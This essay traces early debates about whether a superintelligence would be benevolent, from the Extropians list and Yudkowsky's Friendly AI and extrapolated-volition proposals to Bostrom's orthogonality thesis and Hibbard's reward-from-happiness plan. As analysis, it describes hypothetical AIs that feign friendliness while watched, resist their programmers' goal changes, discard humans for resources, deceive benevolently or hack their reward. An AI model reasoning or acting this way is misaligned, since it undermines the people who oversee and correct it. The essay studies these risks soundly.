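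Yudkowsky replied that Zero Powers had described how a human would feel. Evolution gave humans elaborate machinery for detecting cheats and avoiding exploitation because it helped our ancestors, he argued, but an AI would have no such machinery by default. He was accusing Zero Powers of anthropomorphism, which means expecting a non-human mind to have human motives without a reason to think so. Yudkowsky himself hoped that if all final goals are arbitrary, which he now called the default scenario, a superintelligence would do what we ask "for lack of anything better to do". But this has the same gap as his Interim Goal System, since a mind with no goals has no reason to do what we ask either.

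The charge of anthropomorphism applies to hopes as well as fears. If we have no grounds to expect resentment from an AI, we have no grounds to expect gratitude either. But some motives don't depend on a human past, so Wallace (2007), in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, makes too strong a claim in saying that the whole question of friendly versus unfriendly AI rests on anthropomorphism. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, give the example of a superintelligence that only wants to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Whatever it felt, it could use more electricity and more computers, and it would still want the resources we live on. So for each of the hopeful arguments, it matters whether the motive it relies on is peculiar to humans or useful to almost any mind.

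### Gratitude and the lessons of trade

A member called xgl saw no reason to expect gratitude from an engineered mind, which would have "no parents, no siblings, no competition, no breast-feeding". Lorrey disagreed, arguing that an AI built by humans is, like them, a product of millions of years of evolution. He expected it to quickly grasp that it owes its existence to its creators, is living through a kind of childhood, and needs their help to become independent.

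Lorrey was right about the ancestry, but being designed by evolved humans doesn't make a machine grateful. A system that learns from human writing might acquire gratitude from it, because people write a lot about what they owe each other, but it could also learn to write a convincing letter of thanks without wanting to repay anyone. Bostrom had pointed to this gap between recognising the good and being moved by it.

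Lorrey's other argument doesn't depend on gratitude. He thought the AI would learn how markets work and would help humans with their problems to earn more processing power and autonomy. This avoids the charge of anthropomorphism, because a mind with almost any goal could use more processing power. But the argument works only while humans control something the AI needs, and Lorrey himself described the AI's dependence as a stage on the way to independence. He also said, in a passage that Allsop quoted the next day, that the AI would develop at its own accelerating rate while most of civilisation moved at biological speed. If so, the stage would be short, and we could infer little from the AI's good behaviour during it about how it would behave afterwards.

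Molloy made the trade argument more bluntly, saying that smart but poor people go to work for rich dumb people all the time. Leitl replied, "Do you work for rabbits?" and asked what we could give a superhuman AI that it couldn't get for itself.

Economists answer this with the principle of comparative advantage. Someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade, because her time is limited and best spent on what she does best. A superintelligence might therefore buy some simple service from humans even if it could do the job faster itself. But the principle assumes that each party keeps what it owns. To use invented numbers, suppose that a person's work is worth 3 units a year to the machine, and that the machine could get 100 units a year from the land and energy that keep her alive. It would then gain 97 more units a year by taking those resources than by trading with her.

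Earlier in the month, Leitl had written that cooperation emerges when agents meet repeatedly, can recognise those they have dealt with before, and measurably profit from dealing with each other. He thought humans and a superintelligence would meet the first two conditions but not the third. We don't do profitable business with an ant colony under a tree three streets away, he wrote, and a superintelligence would gain as little from us, so it would see us as either hostile or insignificant. Muehlhauser and Bostrom later compared our bargaining position to that of chimpanzees facing humans.

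As a fallback, Lorrey expected proper oversight systems to put down any superintelligence that turned out to be sociopathic, which he regarded as a malfunction. He imagined that such controls would be a main subject of research at the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky thought that nobody does research in this area. In his view, programmers instead get it right the first time, by designing an AI that is their friend and therefore helps to correct their mistakes.

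Zero Powers accused Yudkowsky of anthropomorphism in turn. Friendship and returning favours are evolved human habits too, he wrote, so how could anyone teach an AI friendship without teaching it about enmity, or fair exchange without suggesting cheating? Yudkowsky answered that the AI would trust its programmers only if they really were friendly, which would make trusting them the logically correct decision. This explains why the AI would believe them, but not why it would wish them well. A better answer is that an AI could understand how to cheat without wanting to. Yudkowsky also thought the programmers had to supply the friendship, and didn't predict that it would arise by itself.

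### Plenty and the value of diversity

Allsop gave the warmest account of how a superintelligence might treat humans. Others in the thread had compared humans to ants, but Allsop thought ants were probably little more than automata without feelings, so he asked readers to imagine being created by a pack of dogs. In that position, he would notice how dogs behave around smells and want to know what it was like. Once the dogs had helped him share their sense of smell, he would want to return the favour by letting them see in colour. He also rejected the idea that the creators would be left behind, arguing that if they could build something better than themselves, they could surely improve themselves to match it.

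He had an argument for people who found this sentimental. Humans spend a tiny fraction of their effort on ants, but they do study them and try to save endangered species. As a civilisation grows, that fraction can shrink while the total still rises, because ".1% of a billion" is a lot more than 1% of 10. The arithmetic is correct:

- 1% of 10 is 0.1.
- 0.1% of 1,000,000,000 is 1,000,000.

The share falls to a tenth of what it was, total resources grow a hundred-million-fold, and the amount spent on the weaker beings grows ten-million-fold. In general, the help they get is

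*help* = *share* × *total*,

and it increases whenever the total grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. If resources double and the share falls by 40%, help rises by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). If the share falls by 60%, help drops by a fifth (2 × 0.4 = 0.8).

Allsop asked why our effort on behalf of ants and dogs would ever decrease, and the formula shows two ways. One is that the share falls to zero, or was zero from the start, because zero per cent of a billion is still zero. Humans spend something on ants because some humans find ants interesting or think that losing a species is bad. The example therefore shows that a mind with great resources can do a lot for others if it cares about them a little, but it isn't evidence about a mind that doesn't care at all.

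The other way is through everything else the rich mind does. Allsop's poor civilisation gives the ants 0.1 units and uses 9.9 elsewhere, while his rich one gives them 1,000,000 and uses 999,000,000 elsewhere. Other activity therefore rises from 99 units per unit of help to 999. If that activity doesn't touch the ants, they are much better off. But if it uses the same ground, they may lose their nests even though they are getting more help than ever. The argument works only if nothing else the AI wants competes for the matter and energy that humans need.

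Physics gives Allsop some support here. *Welfare Biology and AI*, an essay about what AI might do with the Sun, puts the sunlight the Earth absorbs at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and its figure for 1% of the Sun's output implies a total of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The Earth therefore absorbs a little under half a billionth of the Sun's output. A superintelligence could leave us that sunlight and collect all the rest, giving up about a two-millionth of the 0.1% that Allsop had in mind.

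But sparing us would take only a small share of a superintelligence's resources late in its growth. When it is new, its resources are closer to Allsop's 10 than to his billion, and the Earth is nearly everything within its reach. Sparing us would then take the largest share of its resources, just when it had the most use for them.

Allsop's other reason was diversity. He wrote that there is an infinite amount to explore, and that a universe missing a sentient species will never be as good as one that includes everyone. Jon Reeves similarly asked why an AI wouldn't value diversity when most intelligent beings seem to. Yudkowsky replied that Reeves was now the one anthropomorphising, since "most intelligent beings" could only mean most humans, and that the claim was false even of humans. He called diversity a supergoal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake, and asked how it was supposed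 to get into an arbitrary piece of source code.

Allsop's own posts make the difficulty worse. In one, he said that a mind is truly free only when it can rewire what it enjoys, and looked forward to making paperwork as enjoyable as sex. A superintelligence that could do this could also remove any loneliness it felt in a universe without humans. In another post, he suggested that there might be an absolute best for everyone, and that what is best is by definition what we all want. His superintelligence wouldn't need a taste for variety if that were true, and nothing guarantees that it would have one otherwise. His examples of the dogs and the colours therefore relied on the moral convergence that Yudkowsky had defended two years earlier.

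A more recent version avoids some of this by treating diversity as useful. In a post addressed to the AIs that will one day read it, the science-fiction writer David Brin (2026) argues for keeping many types of AI, different enough to hold each other accountable. He would also include natural and cyborg humans as far as they are capable. He says that top-down rule by a few monoliths is stable but also sterile and brittle, and that open, positive-sum competition produced the AIs in the first place. Even an AI that doesn't value variety for its own sake can see that unchecked rulers make mistakes. But Brin concedes that checks are inconvenient for anyone who is already a monolith, and he mostly defends a variety of AIs. If humans are too slow to catch an AI's errors, they would be included only as a courtesy.

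### What it would cost to exterminate us

Reeves thought Zero Powers should have asked why an AI would be *unfriendly*. He argued that killing or enslaving several billion people would surely take even a superintelligence a lot of time and energy, and asked what motive it could have.

Yudkowsky replied, "None." The worry was that a superintelligence would see no difference between humans and other matter, and would use us for "spare parts". Let *K* be what the machine loses by removing humanity, and *G* what it gains from the matter, land and energy this frees. An indifferent machine removes us when *G* > *K*. Reeves had counted only *K*, but a large *K* protects us only if *G* is smaller.

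*K* might not be large either. Leitl mocked the idea that something which absorbs a star's entire output in its infancy would struggle to sterilise the surface of a small planet, in a remark Molloy quoted in a post of 24 September. On 7 September, Leitl had also argued that a campaign against humans might be unnecessary, because he expected the extinction of all biology "as a side effect of them going about their business". In that case the machine would use no extra resources to get rid of us, and would have to use some to avoid it.

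Waste heat is a simple example, since all machinery gives it off. According to *Welfare Biology and AI*, machines on Earth that released 1% as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun would warm it by about 0.7 degrees. If they released 1% of the Sun's total output, they would destroy the planet's surface within days. A superintelligence on that scale would have its own reasons to move its machines into space, where they can shed heat much more easily. But if it were indifferent to us, it would move them when the heat became a problem for the machines, which can probably stand more heat than we can.

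A later essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, takes up almost the same question as Reeves, whether an AI might let us live because it has no reason to go out of its way to kill us. The essay argues that an AI indifferent to sentient life would destroy that life. An indifferent AI might not do so at once, but Reeves needed indifference to be safe, and it is safe only if we are never in the AI's way.

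A better argument about resources is that the AI might later regret destroying the biosphere. *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, admits that preserving the biosphere means giving up other uses of the same resources. It suggests that this may still take less than destroying the biosphere and bringing it back later, and adds that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI. The argument has some force for a machine that might one day want us for study or company but, like Bostrom's moral insurance, none for a machine that will never care.

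### Friendliness as the intelligent policy

Molloy thought that friendliness and intelligence went together. He wrote that humanity's "Mind Children", Moravec's name for our machine descendants, would want to be friendly "because it's the intelligent way to go". In support, he claimed elsewhere in the thread that the most intelligent animals are usually the most cooperative and the easiest to train, and that dangerous criminals are almost always of average intelligence or below. He also argued that superintelligences that grew up in a free market would have to make money and curry favour with the right people to acquire power.

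Leitl answered that humans are intelligent and are still the biggest predators and "inflictors of agony" on the planet. He didn't think intelligence had made them unusually cruel, and supposed that cats or weasels in the same position would have done worse. He argued that intelligence lets a creature pursue whatever it already wants on a larger scale. The human record is enough to refute the claim that intelligence makes creatures kind, especially to species that can't do anything for them in return. It doesn't show that intelligence makes them cruel, since humans have also used theirs to create vaccines and wildlife reserves.

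Molloy's point about the market is the trade argument again. It gives a superintelligence a reason to please whoever can reward it, and Molloy said that finding favour with the right superintelligences would matter more than finding it with the right people. He later argued that AIs would be friendly to each other, and said that "perhaps" their friendliness would extend to "you and me".

Molloy also proposed making millions of AIs, letting the friendliest reproduce and terminating the rest. He thought that after many generations they would be more trustworthy than any human. Leitl asked how anyone would supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would be hostile in any possible situation. Late in September, Leitl added that the only AI that would matter in the end was the first to improve itself in a runaway loop, and that Molloy had given no reason why that one should stay friendly.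 Molloy's plan is also weak because a breeder can select only for the behaviour he sees, so an AI that merely acts friendly while it is being watched will reproduce along with those that are friendly.

Molloy's idea of friendliness also promised humans very little. He suspected that AI would befriend "those who befriend intelligence" and sterilise the rest. When Leitl warned of the extinction of all life on Earth, Molloy replied that this sounded "a bit harsh" but would be worth it if it guaranteed that something wonderful enough to cause it would emerge. Molloy joked a lot, so it is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

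Allsop had a gentler version of the same idea. He thought that beings compete to survive only until they are intelligent enough to make progress on purpose, and that they then communicate and share, because anyone's growth benefits everyone. James Rogers, another list member, replied that the rules don't change at all. In his view, intelligent rivals still compete fiercely, but they can predict what they would lose by each move, so they prefer subtle manipulation to brute force, and when they see they are losing, they give way early to limit the damage.

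The next day Rogers illustrated this with warfare. An army that doesn't know where its enemy is needs heavy armour and wastes firepower on targets that may not exist, while a well-informed army can rely on speed. He argued that if the gap in information is wide enough, the quality and number of weapons hardly matter, and gave the Gulf War as an example. This is a reason to expect less destruction between rivals who are about equally clever. Against a superintelligence, though, we would be the badly informed army, and we might lose everything important without a fight, noticing only afterwards that there had been a contest. Leitl and another contributor, Christian Weisgerber, thought that even the physical struggle would return, since copying, variation and limited resources are enough to keep selection going.

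### A society of Webminds

Goertzel, who was much more hopeful than Leitl, also answered Molloy's claim. His company was building an AI program called Webmind, and he expected the internet to fill with communities of such programs, which people could later join to form a "global brain". On 1 October 2000 he posted an extract from his forthcoming book *Creating Internet Intelligence* on SL4, and Brian Atkins forwarded it to the Extropians the next day. Goertzel wasn't very worried about AI turning evil by itself, since Webminds would develop by serving people rather than hunting prey. He worried more about evil humans using it. But discussions inside the company had convinced him that the global brain would have the flaws of human society too, though he hoped to a lesser degree.

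Goertzel reasoned that a programmer could make a Webmind compassionate by having its happiness rise when those it dealt with were happy. If Webminds also wanted to find patterns, satisfy users and earn payment for good answers, he argued, compassion would make the whole community work better. He said that simulations supported this, though he gave no details and nobody had yet built a large network. But he also reasoned that if somebody introduced a selfish Webmind, it would take help from everyone, give none and do better than its neighbours. Others would then copy it until the compassionate society dissolved.

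Goertzel thought a central authority could never restrict the internet to compassionate Webminds, because nobody owns the internet. The only other remedy he saw was for compassionate Webminds to refuse to deal with selfish ones, even at a short-term loss. To do that, they have to recognise selfishness from the outside, but selfish Webminds will learn to fool them, and some compassionate ones will look selfish by accident and suffer for it.

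A small model, which is not Goertzel's, shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a compassionate Webmind spends *c* on helping others and would receive help worth *b* if everyone dealt with it. A fraction *q* of the community refuses to deal with selfish Webminds, and a fraction *f* wrongly refuses to deal with compassionate ones. The compassionate Webmind gets (1 − *f*)*b* − *c* and the selfish one gets (1 − *q*)*b*, so compassion pays only if

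(*q* − *f*) × *b* > *c*.

If *b* is 5, *c* is 1 and *f* is 10%, compassion earns 3.5 and selfishness earns 2.5 when half the community spots a selfish Webmind. If selfish Webminds get better at hiding and only a quarter of the community spots them, selfishness earns 3.75 and compassion starts to die out.

Greater intelligence doesn't obviously help, because it improves both detecting and hiding. Goertzel thought the two probably balanced out, and concluded that how good a society is has little to do with how intelligent its members are. He put his hope in adaptability. Humans are stuck with impulses that suited tribal life, while Webminds could rewire themselves to be less violent. But they could also rewire themselves to be more selfish, and would have a reason to in a community where selfish members do better. Even if Webminds became compassionate toward one another, humans would benefit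 only if Webminds still counted them among those whose happiness matters.

### A humble superintelligence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel offers a newer form of the hope in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). He agrees with Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but he doesn't share their near-certainty, partly because we might design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral.

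A humble mind thinks it is right but sees a significant chance that it is wrong. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a professor who teaches Kant and can easily out-argue her students, but still accepts that one of them may have understood a passage better than she has. Imagining an expert who disagrees with her helps her do this, and a superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence that disagrees. A cautious mind tests an intervention on a small scale, waits to see how others react, and often doesn't do what it thinks best if that would be disruptive. A multilateral mind seeks the support of others, including humans and differently designed AIs, before it acts, and does so without manipulating them.

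Schwitzgebel argues for caution because, if everyone does whatever they calculate to be best, a single dissenter can impose a change that 99% of people think is a mistake. The risk grows with the number of minds able to act. If each of 100 minds independently has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that some drastic step is good, and any one of them can take it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Schwitzgebel adds that a superintelligence often couldn't predict what another would do without working through all of its reasoning. Even a very clever mind would therefore have reason to move slowly, much as Edmund Burke argued against sudden change after the French Revolution.

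Molloy and Allsop hoped that intelligence would bring humility with it, but Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that it does. He proposes designing a superintelligence to be humble, and says this could "probably" be done, but doesn't explain how. It also matters what the machine is humble about. A superintelligence that wants to cover the Earth with computers might be very open-minded about the best way to do it and never wonder whether it should. For humility to protect us, the machine has to care about a question on which we might be right and it might be wrong, such as what would be best for everyone.

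Schwitzgebel also draws on Daoism to imagine a superintelligence that views humans as a nature lover views wild animals, valuing their untamed lives and letting nature take its sometimes painful course. A reader, Jared Harris, objected that such an AI might end up preserving natural beauty against our wishes, or managing us so discreetly that we thought we had done everything ourselves. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. An anonymous commenter added that an advanced AI could very believably take this attitude, which would give it almost unlimited licence to experiment on us.

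## The reply that an AI has the goals its designers give it

Yudkowsky's own answer to Zero Powers did not rely on gratitude or trade. On 7 September 2000, in the post where he accused Reeves of anthropomorphism, he gave a "very simple reason" why an AI would have the supergoal of being friendly to humans: "Because the programming team put it there." Less than two years earlier, Bostrom had proposed building strong moral drives into superintelligences, and Yudkowsky had called this proposal exactly the wrong answer.

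On the new view, nobody has to explain why a mind would start caring about humans on its own. Instead, the programmers have to choose the right goal, get it into the machine, and make sure the goal survives when the machine rewrites itself. Yudkowsky worked on these problems for years. He didn't want any programmer's moral opinions to be final, so his designs still reflected some of his earlier trust in intelligence.

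### A goal the AI can correct

Yudkowsky gave up that trust slowly. When he revised *The Singularitarian Principles* in April 2001, he still thought that a superintelligence would probably be super-ethical, though he wrote that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". He refused to hope for any future that went against an ultimate good, if one existed, and otherwise he would choose endless growth for every human being. He also argued that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence. He preferred the superintelligence because "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive", but three years later he was warning people about blindly destructive superintelligences.

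*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, June 2001) defined Friendly AI by its behaviour, as AI that benefits humans and doesn't harm them, and that must stay this way however far it improves. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. One of his quick summaries of the goal included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he meant this for human readers and didn't expect it to make sense to an infant AI.

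Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and direct cars there, whatever its programmers believed. Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if one programmer got it wrong, and a "truly perfect" one would do it even if all of them did. The example makes this look easier than it is, because the two parties want the same thing. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't think of a real dispute like this.

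His design for getting close to this ideal worked roughly as follows:

- Friendliness is the AI's only supergoal. Everything else it wants, including its own survival, is a subgoal that it keeps only while it serves Friendliness.
- The AI treats its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. It does not treat the description as a definition.
- What the programmers tell the AI counts as evidence about that outside thing, so the AI has a reason to listen when they say it has made a mistake.
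- The AI also considers how it came to have its goals. If it finds that a typing error produced one of them, it discards the goal, because the programmers never intended it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second step matters. Suppose that an AI's description of Friendliness has a 70% chance of being right. Acting on it at once produces 100 units of good if it is right and 200 units of harm if it is wrong. Asking the programmers first reduces the good by 5 units but lets them fix any mistake, so it produces 95 units either way. Acting at once produces an average of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 units, so the AI should ask. An AI that treats the description as the definition of Friendliness assumes that it can't be wrong. It therefore expects 100 units from acting at once and 95 from asking, so it acts. If the programmers try to change its goal, it has a reason to stop them.

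But somebody still has to tell the AI what its hypothesis is about and what counts as evidence for it. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky later described changing his mind, made this point about the older plan. The reader had once shared Yudkowsky's theory of ethics, but gave it up on realising that nobody can program a search for objective morality without specifying what would count as finding it. A search for Friendliness needs the same kind of specification, and if the programmers get it wrong, the AI will correct its goals towards the wrong thing.

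### What we would want if we knew more

Yudkowsky made his next attempt at the specification in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay he first called *Collective Volition*. He divided the work into three problems. He thought it relatively straightforward, at least in theory, to keep a well-specified goal stable while an AI modifies itself. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder. The hardest problem was designing a framework for the goal that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". An AI rewarded whenever somebody presses a button might fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing its reward, he wrote, and one trained to make humans smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces. He compared arguing about what is nice to planning the victory party before the revolution.

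His proposal starts from a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A obeys his decision but doesn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky called this his volition. The AI's task is to work out the volition of humanity as a whole, and its main steps are these:

1. The AI builds a detailed model of each person, perhaps from a complete reading of the brain.
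2. It works out what each person would want if they knew more and thought faster. Somebody might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but prefer a simpler method after another week of thought.
3. It takes account of who people wish they were. Suppose that Fred decides to murder Steve. He says that Steve is dangerous, but he really just hates him. If Fred also wants to become someone who doesn't hate, and would be horrified by the murder once his hatred faded, then the murder isn't part of his volition.
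4. It models how people would influence each other as they grew up together, since a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.
5. It looks for wishes on which the results agree, and acts on those. Where humanity's course depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, it leaves the options open.

The fifth step gives more weight to strong and clear preferences. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. With invented weights, if 60 people each count for 1 and 10 people each count for 8, the smaller group wins by 80 to 60.

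The AI should also listen more readily to "no" than to "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify urging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI calls a programmer or shuts itself down instead of guessing.

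Whatever humanity would want can then replace the whole procedure, including the rules about agreement. Yudkowsky changed his mind about those rules two days after writing them, because he realised that people might never escape rules that demanded too much compromise. He left both versions in the essay and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

He had a good reason for such a roundabout method. Many people wanted to give an AI a short list of moral principles, and he thought any such list would leave out most of what people care about. He imagined human values as a sum of hundreds of parts,

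*U(x)* = *U₁(x)* + *U₂(x)* + … + *U₂₄₅(x)*.

If programmers copy only the first ten parts, the AI will give up any amount of the other 235 for a tiny gain in the ten. For instance, it might keep us perfectly safe but take away our freedom. The principles might also be wrong. Americans in 1800 who wrote their morality into a superintelligence might have preserved slavery for ever, and Yudkowsky expected people of the future to be as horrified by something we now find normal as we are by slavery.

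Yudkowsky also wanted a rule that his enemies could accept. He imagined advising al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and feared making a mistake. They would ignore advice to give up Islam, just as he would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. But each side could ask the other to distrust its present opinions and include the whole world in the extrapolation. This works only for people who suspect they might be wrong. Yudkowsky assumed the programmers were that cautious because he thought incautious ones would fail at the technical work and kill everyone anyway.

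The essay also allows for his old belief. If there is a moral argument so compelling that any human who heard it with an open mind would accept it, the extrapolation will find it and the AI will follow it. Yudkowsky no longer expected this to happen. His 1998 view had required every sufficiently intelligent mind to reach the same answer, while the new plan required only enough agreement among humans, who have far more in common with each other than with an arbitrary machine.

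### Objections to extrapolated volition

On Overcoming Bias, Phil Goetz objected that the method can help humanity achieve its deepest goals but can't improve them. If morality has an objective side, any flaws in those goals would be permanent. Yudkowsky replied that Goetz was still looking for "a mysterious essence of rightness", something that could be right even if the whole human species had the wrong standards. Another commenter answered that if the two approaches conflicted, humanity wouldn't want to follow Goetz's. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that humanity would be right. A moral realist will still think we could all be mistaken, even after a lot of reflection.

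Recent critics doubt that even humans share a single answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats extrapolated volition as perhaps the purest version of the idea that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help it discover, and rejects that framing as not very useful. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) argues that extrapolated volition treats moral disagreement as a mistake about some deeper truth. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that ideas of human flourishing lead to a coherent endpoint, and favours working with many people and organisations pursuing different goals.

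These criticisms are partly unfair to the 2004 essay, in which Yudkowsky called a grand unifying theory of morality "quite unlikely" and wanted the AI to act only where people's wishes agreed. If those wishes rarely agree, the AI will do little or switch itself off. That is a safe way to fail, but humanity would then depend on the next project, which may be less careful. The proposal is therefore useful only if people would agree on at least a few important matters, such as not wanting to die. Nobody has run the extrapolation, so we don't know how much people would agree on.

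Even complete agreement might produce something we would hate now. *Position* (2026) gives the example of an AI that deceives us because it concludes an idealised humanity would endorse some benevolent deception. The paper proposes requirements, including honesty, that even extrapolated wishes can't override. These would prevent the deception, but somebody has to choose them in advance, and Yudkowsky wanted to spare the programmers that choice.

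Yudkowsky had considered a different safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before the AI started. But a judge can't easily tell moral progress from a disaster. He wrote that most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and that some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. Without a judge, though, nobody would catch an extrapolation that had gone wrong. He thought a judge might turn out to be necessary and left the question open.

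### How Yudkowsky explained his mistake

Yudkowsky also wrote in the 2004 essay that at sixteen he had made a huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked. It led him to think he only needed to build a powerful self-improving machine and "wave it cheerily on its way". He said he didn't acknowledge the problem until he was twenty.

The record from the time only partly supports his account. The message of September 2000 fits it well enough, but he was twenty-one when he published the revised *Principles*, in which he wrote "probably true" and trusted that an intelligence would not be blindly destructive. He also recalled that once he acknowledged the problem, he first asked what would happen if the programmers didn't get it right on the first try. But he had put much the same question to Bostrom in December 1998, as an argument *against* giving a superintelligence any values. His worry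 about the programmers' mistakes therefore came before his change of mind, and it led him first to favor giving the AI no fixed goals, and later to favor giving it goals it could correct.

In an SL4 post of 29 December 2004, Yudkowsky explained why he had believed in "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). His parents and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought they were wrong about humans, and arguing against them set him up to make the opposite mistake about AI. He had also used to say that superintelligence would be beyond human prediction, but that was when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him. He now thought that nobody should start a Friendly AI without a very strong, even if abstract, prediction of its effects.

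Yudkowsky told the story at greater length in a series of blog posts in 2008. *My Childhood Death Spiral* describes how his parents dismissed his questions about religion by saying that experience mattered more than logic. He concluded that anyone who played down intelligence didn't understand it. When somebody later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, this seemed to him like another attempt to play down intelligence. He had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and you can't explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee, so he decided that superintelligence must imply "supermorality".

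The chimpanzee example shows that some moral ideas require intelligence, but not that intelligence is enough. A person needs to be able to count both to run an honest business and to embezzle from one.

This account of an injured child differs from the reasons he gave in the 1990s, which were about the stability of rational goals. Both may be true, since people often find arguments for what they already want to believe. A reply that is evidently his, in the comments on another post in the series, gives a more philosophical reason. Right actions had seemed to him to have "an inherent indescribable rightness about them", which he took to be a fact like any other. In the same thread he agreed that memory can't be trusted. The messages and web pages of 1998 to 2001 are therefore better evidence of what he believed at the time, and the later posts mainly show why he thinks he believed it.

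### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, that great intelligence doesn't require good goals, has become the standard reply to moral convergence. Bostrom's best-known illustration is in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which imagines a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012. By intelligence he meant something like skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends, and he did not include wisdom or good character.

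The main argument for the thesis comes from how planning works. A simple planner goes through four steps:

1. It lists actions it could take.
2. It predicts what would happen after each.
3. It scores each predicted outcome by how well it meets the goal.
4. It chooses the action with the best expected score.

In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σ *P(o | a)* × *U(o)*,

where *P(o | a)* is the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, *U(o)* is the score the goal gives that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Most of what we call intelligence goes into finding good actions and getting *P* right. The goal appears only in *U*, and a programmer can change *U* without touching the rest.

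Suppose a planner correctly predicts that a hospital on a piece of land would cure 10,000 people, and that a factory there would produce 50 million paperclips. It will choose the hospital if *U* counts cures and the factory if *U* counts paperclips. Better predictions would help it pursue either goal. Similarly, if you reverse the sign of a chess program's scores, it will use all its skill to find the quickest way to lose.

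An advocate of moral convergence can reply that real minds don't keep their goals separate from their reasoning. Humans don't seem to, since thinking often changes what we want. But the thesis is only that a mind could keep them separate, so one workable design is enough to support it. Bostrom also tried not to depend on Hume's view of motivation. He argued that even if that view is false, a very intelligent agent might have other desires so strong that no moral belief could outweigh them.

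Caplan (2016), an economist who argued with Yudkowsky about the danger of AI, reproduced Yudkowsky's short version of the thesis. It includes the claims that reasoning about means can serve a freely chosen end, that AIs are not automatically nice, and that moral internalism is false. Caplan agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice and assumed that the other claims meant roughly the same thing. They don't, because even if internalism is true, the paperclip maker might keep making paperclips.

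The paperclip maker also has a reason not to become nicer. If it changed its goal, its future self would make fewer paperclips, which is worse by its present standards. Bostrom called this goal-content integrity. An AI's initial goals therefore matter a great deal, since it would have the same reason to keep good ones. In 2003, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence that starts out friendly won't deliberately get rid of its friendliness.

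The thesis implies that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but how likely each goal is depends on who builds the system, how they build it and what they can check. Bostrom allowed for this, and suggested predicting a superintelligence's goals from the competence of its designers or, if it began as a copy of a human mind, from the person it copied. The thesis therefore refutes Yudkowsky's old belief that benevolence is inevitable, but it can't show that benevolence is unlikely.

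People who expect disaster need a further argument, and the usual one is that good goals are hard to specify. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm consider the proposal to make an AI want what we want before it improves itself beyond our control, and conclude that the difficult part is describing what we want. The slogan that an AI has the goals its designers give it hides this difficulty, because the goals they actually put into it may not be the ones they had in mind.

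### Hibbard and Goertzel choose different goals

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, agreed that designers must supply the goals and proposed a way to do it. Simple machines would first learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Programmers would then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that the machines were rewarded for human happiness and punished for unhappiness. He developed the idea in his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*.

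Yudkowsky's example of tiny smiley faces became the standard objection to this plan. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells it: the AI might notice that happy people tend to smile, and then measure its success by how many smiling faces it perceives. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was assuming an absurdly bad version of his idea. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognised happiness better than any human, and it wouldn't mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person.

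Hibbard was right that the objection is unfair if it assumes a superintelligence couldn't tell a drawing of a smile from a contented human being. Today's AI systems can easily do that. But a machine can tell the difference and still have no reason to act on it. Suppose its reward comes from a fixed recogniser, which gives a score of 100 to a town of happy people and, through some flaw that nobody has noticed, 10,000 to a certain pattern of light. A machine that tries to maximise the score will make the pattern, even if it can tell that the pattern isn't a happy person. The more plans it can search through, the more likely it is to find such a flaw. Engineers call this reward hacking, and it is a familiar problem in systems that learn from rewards.

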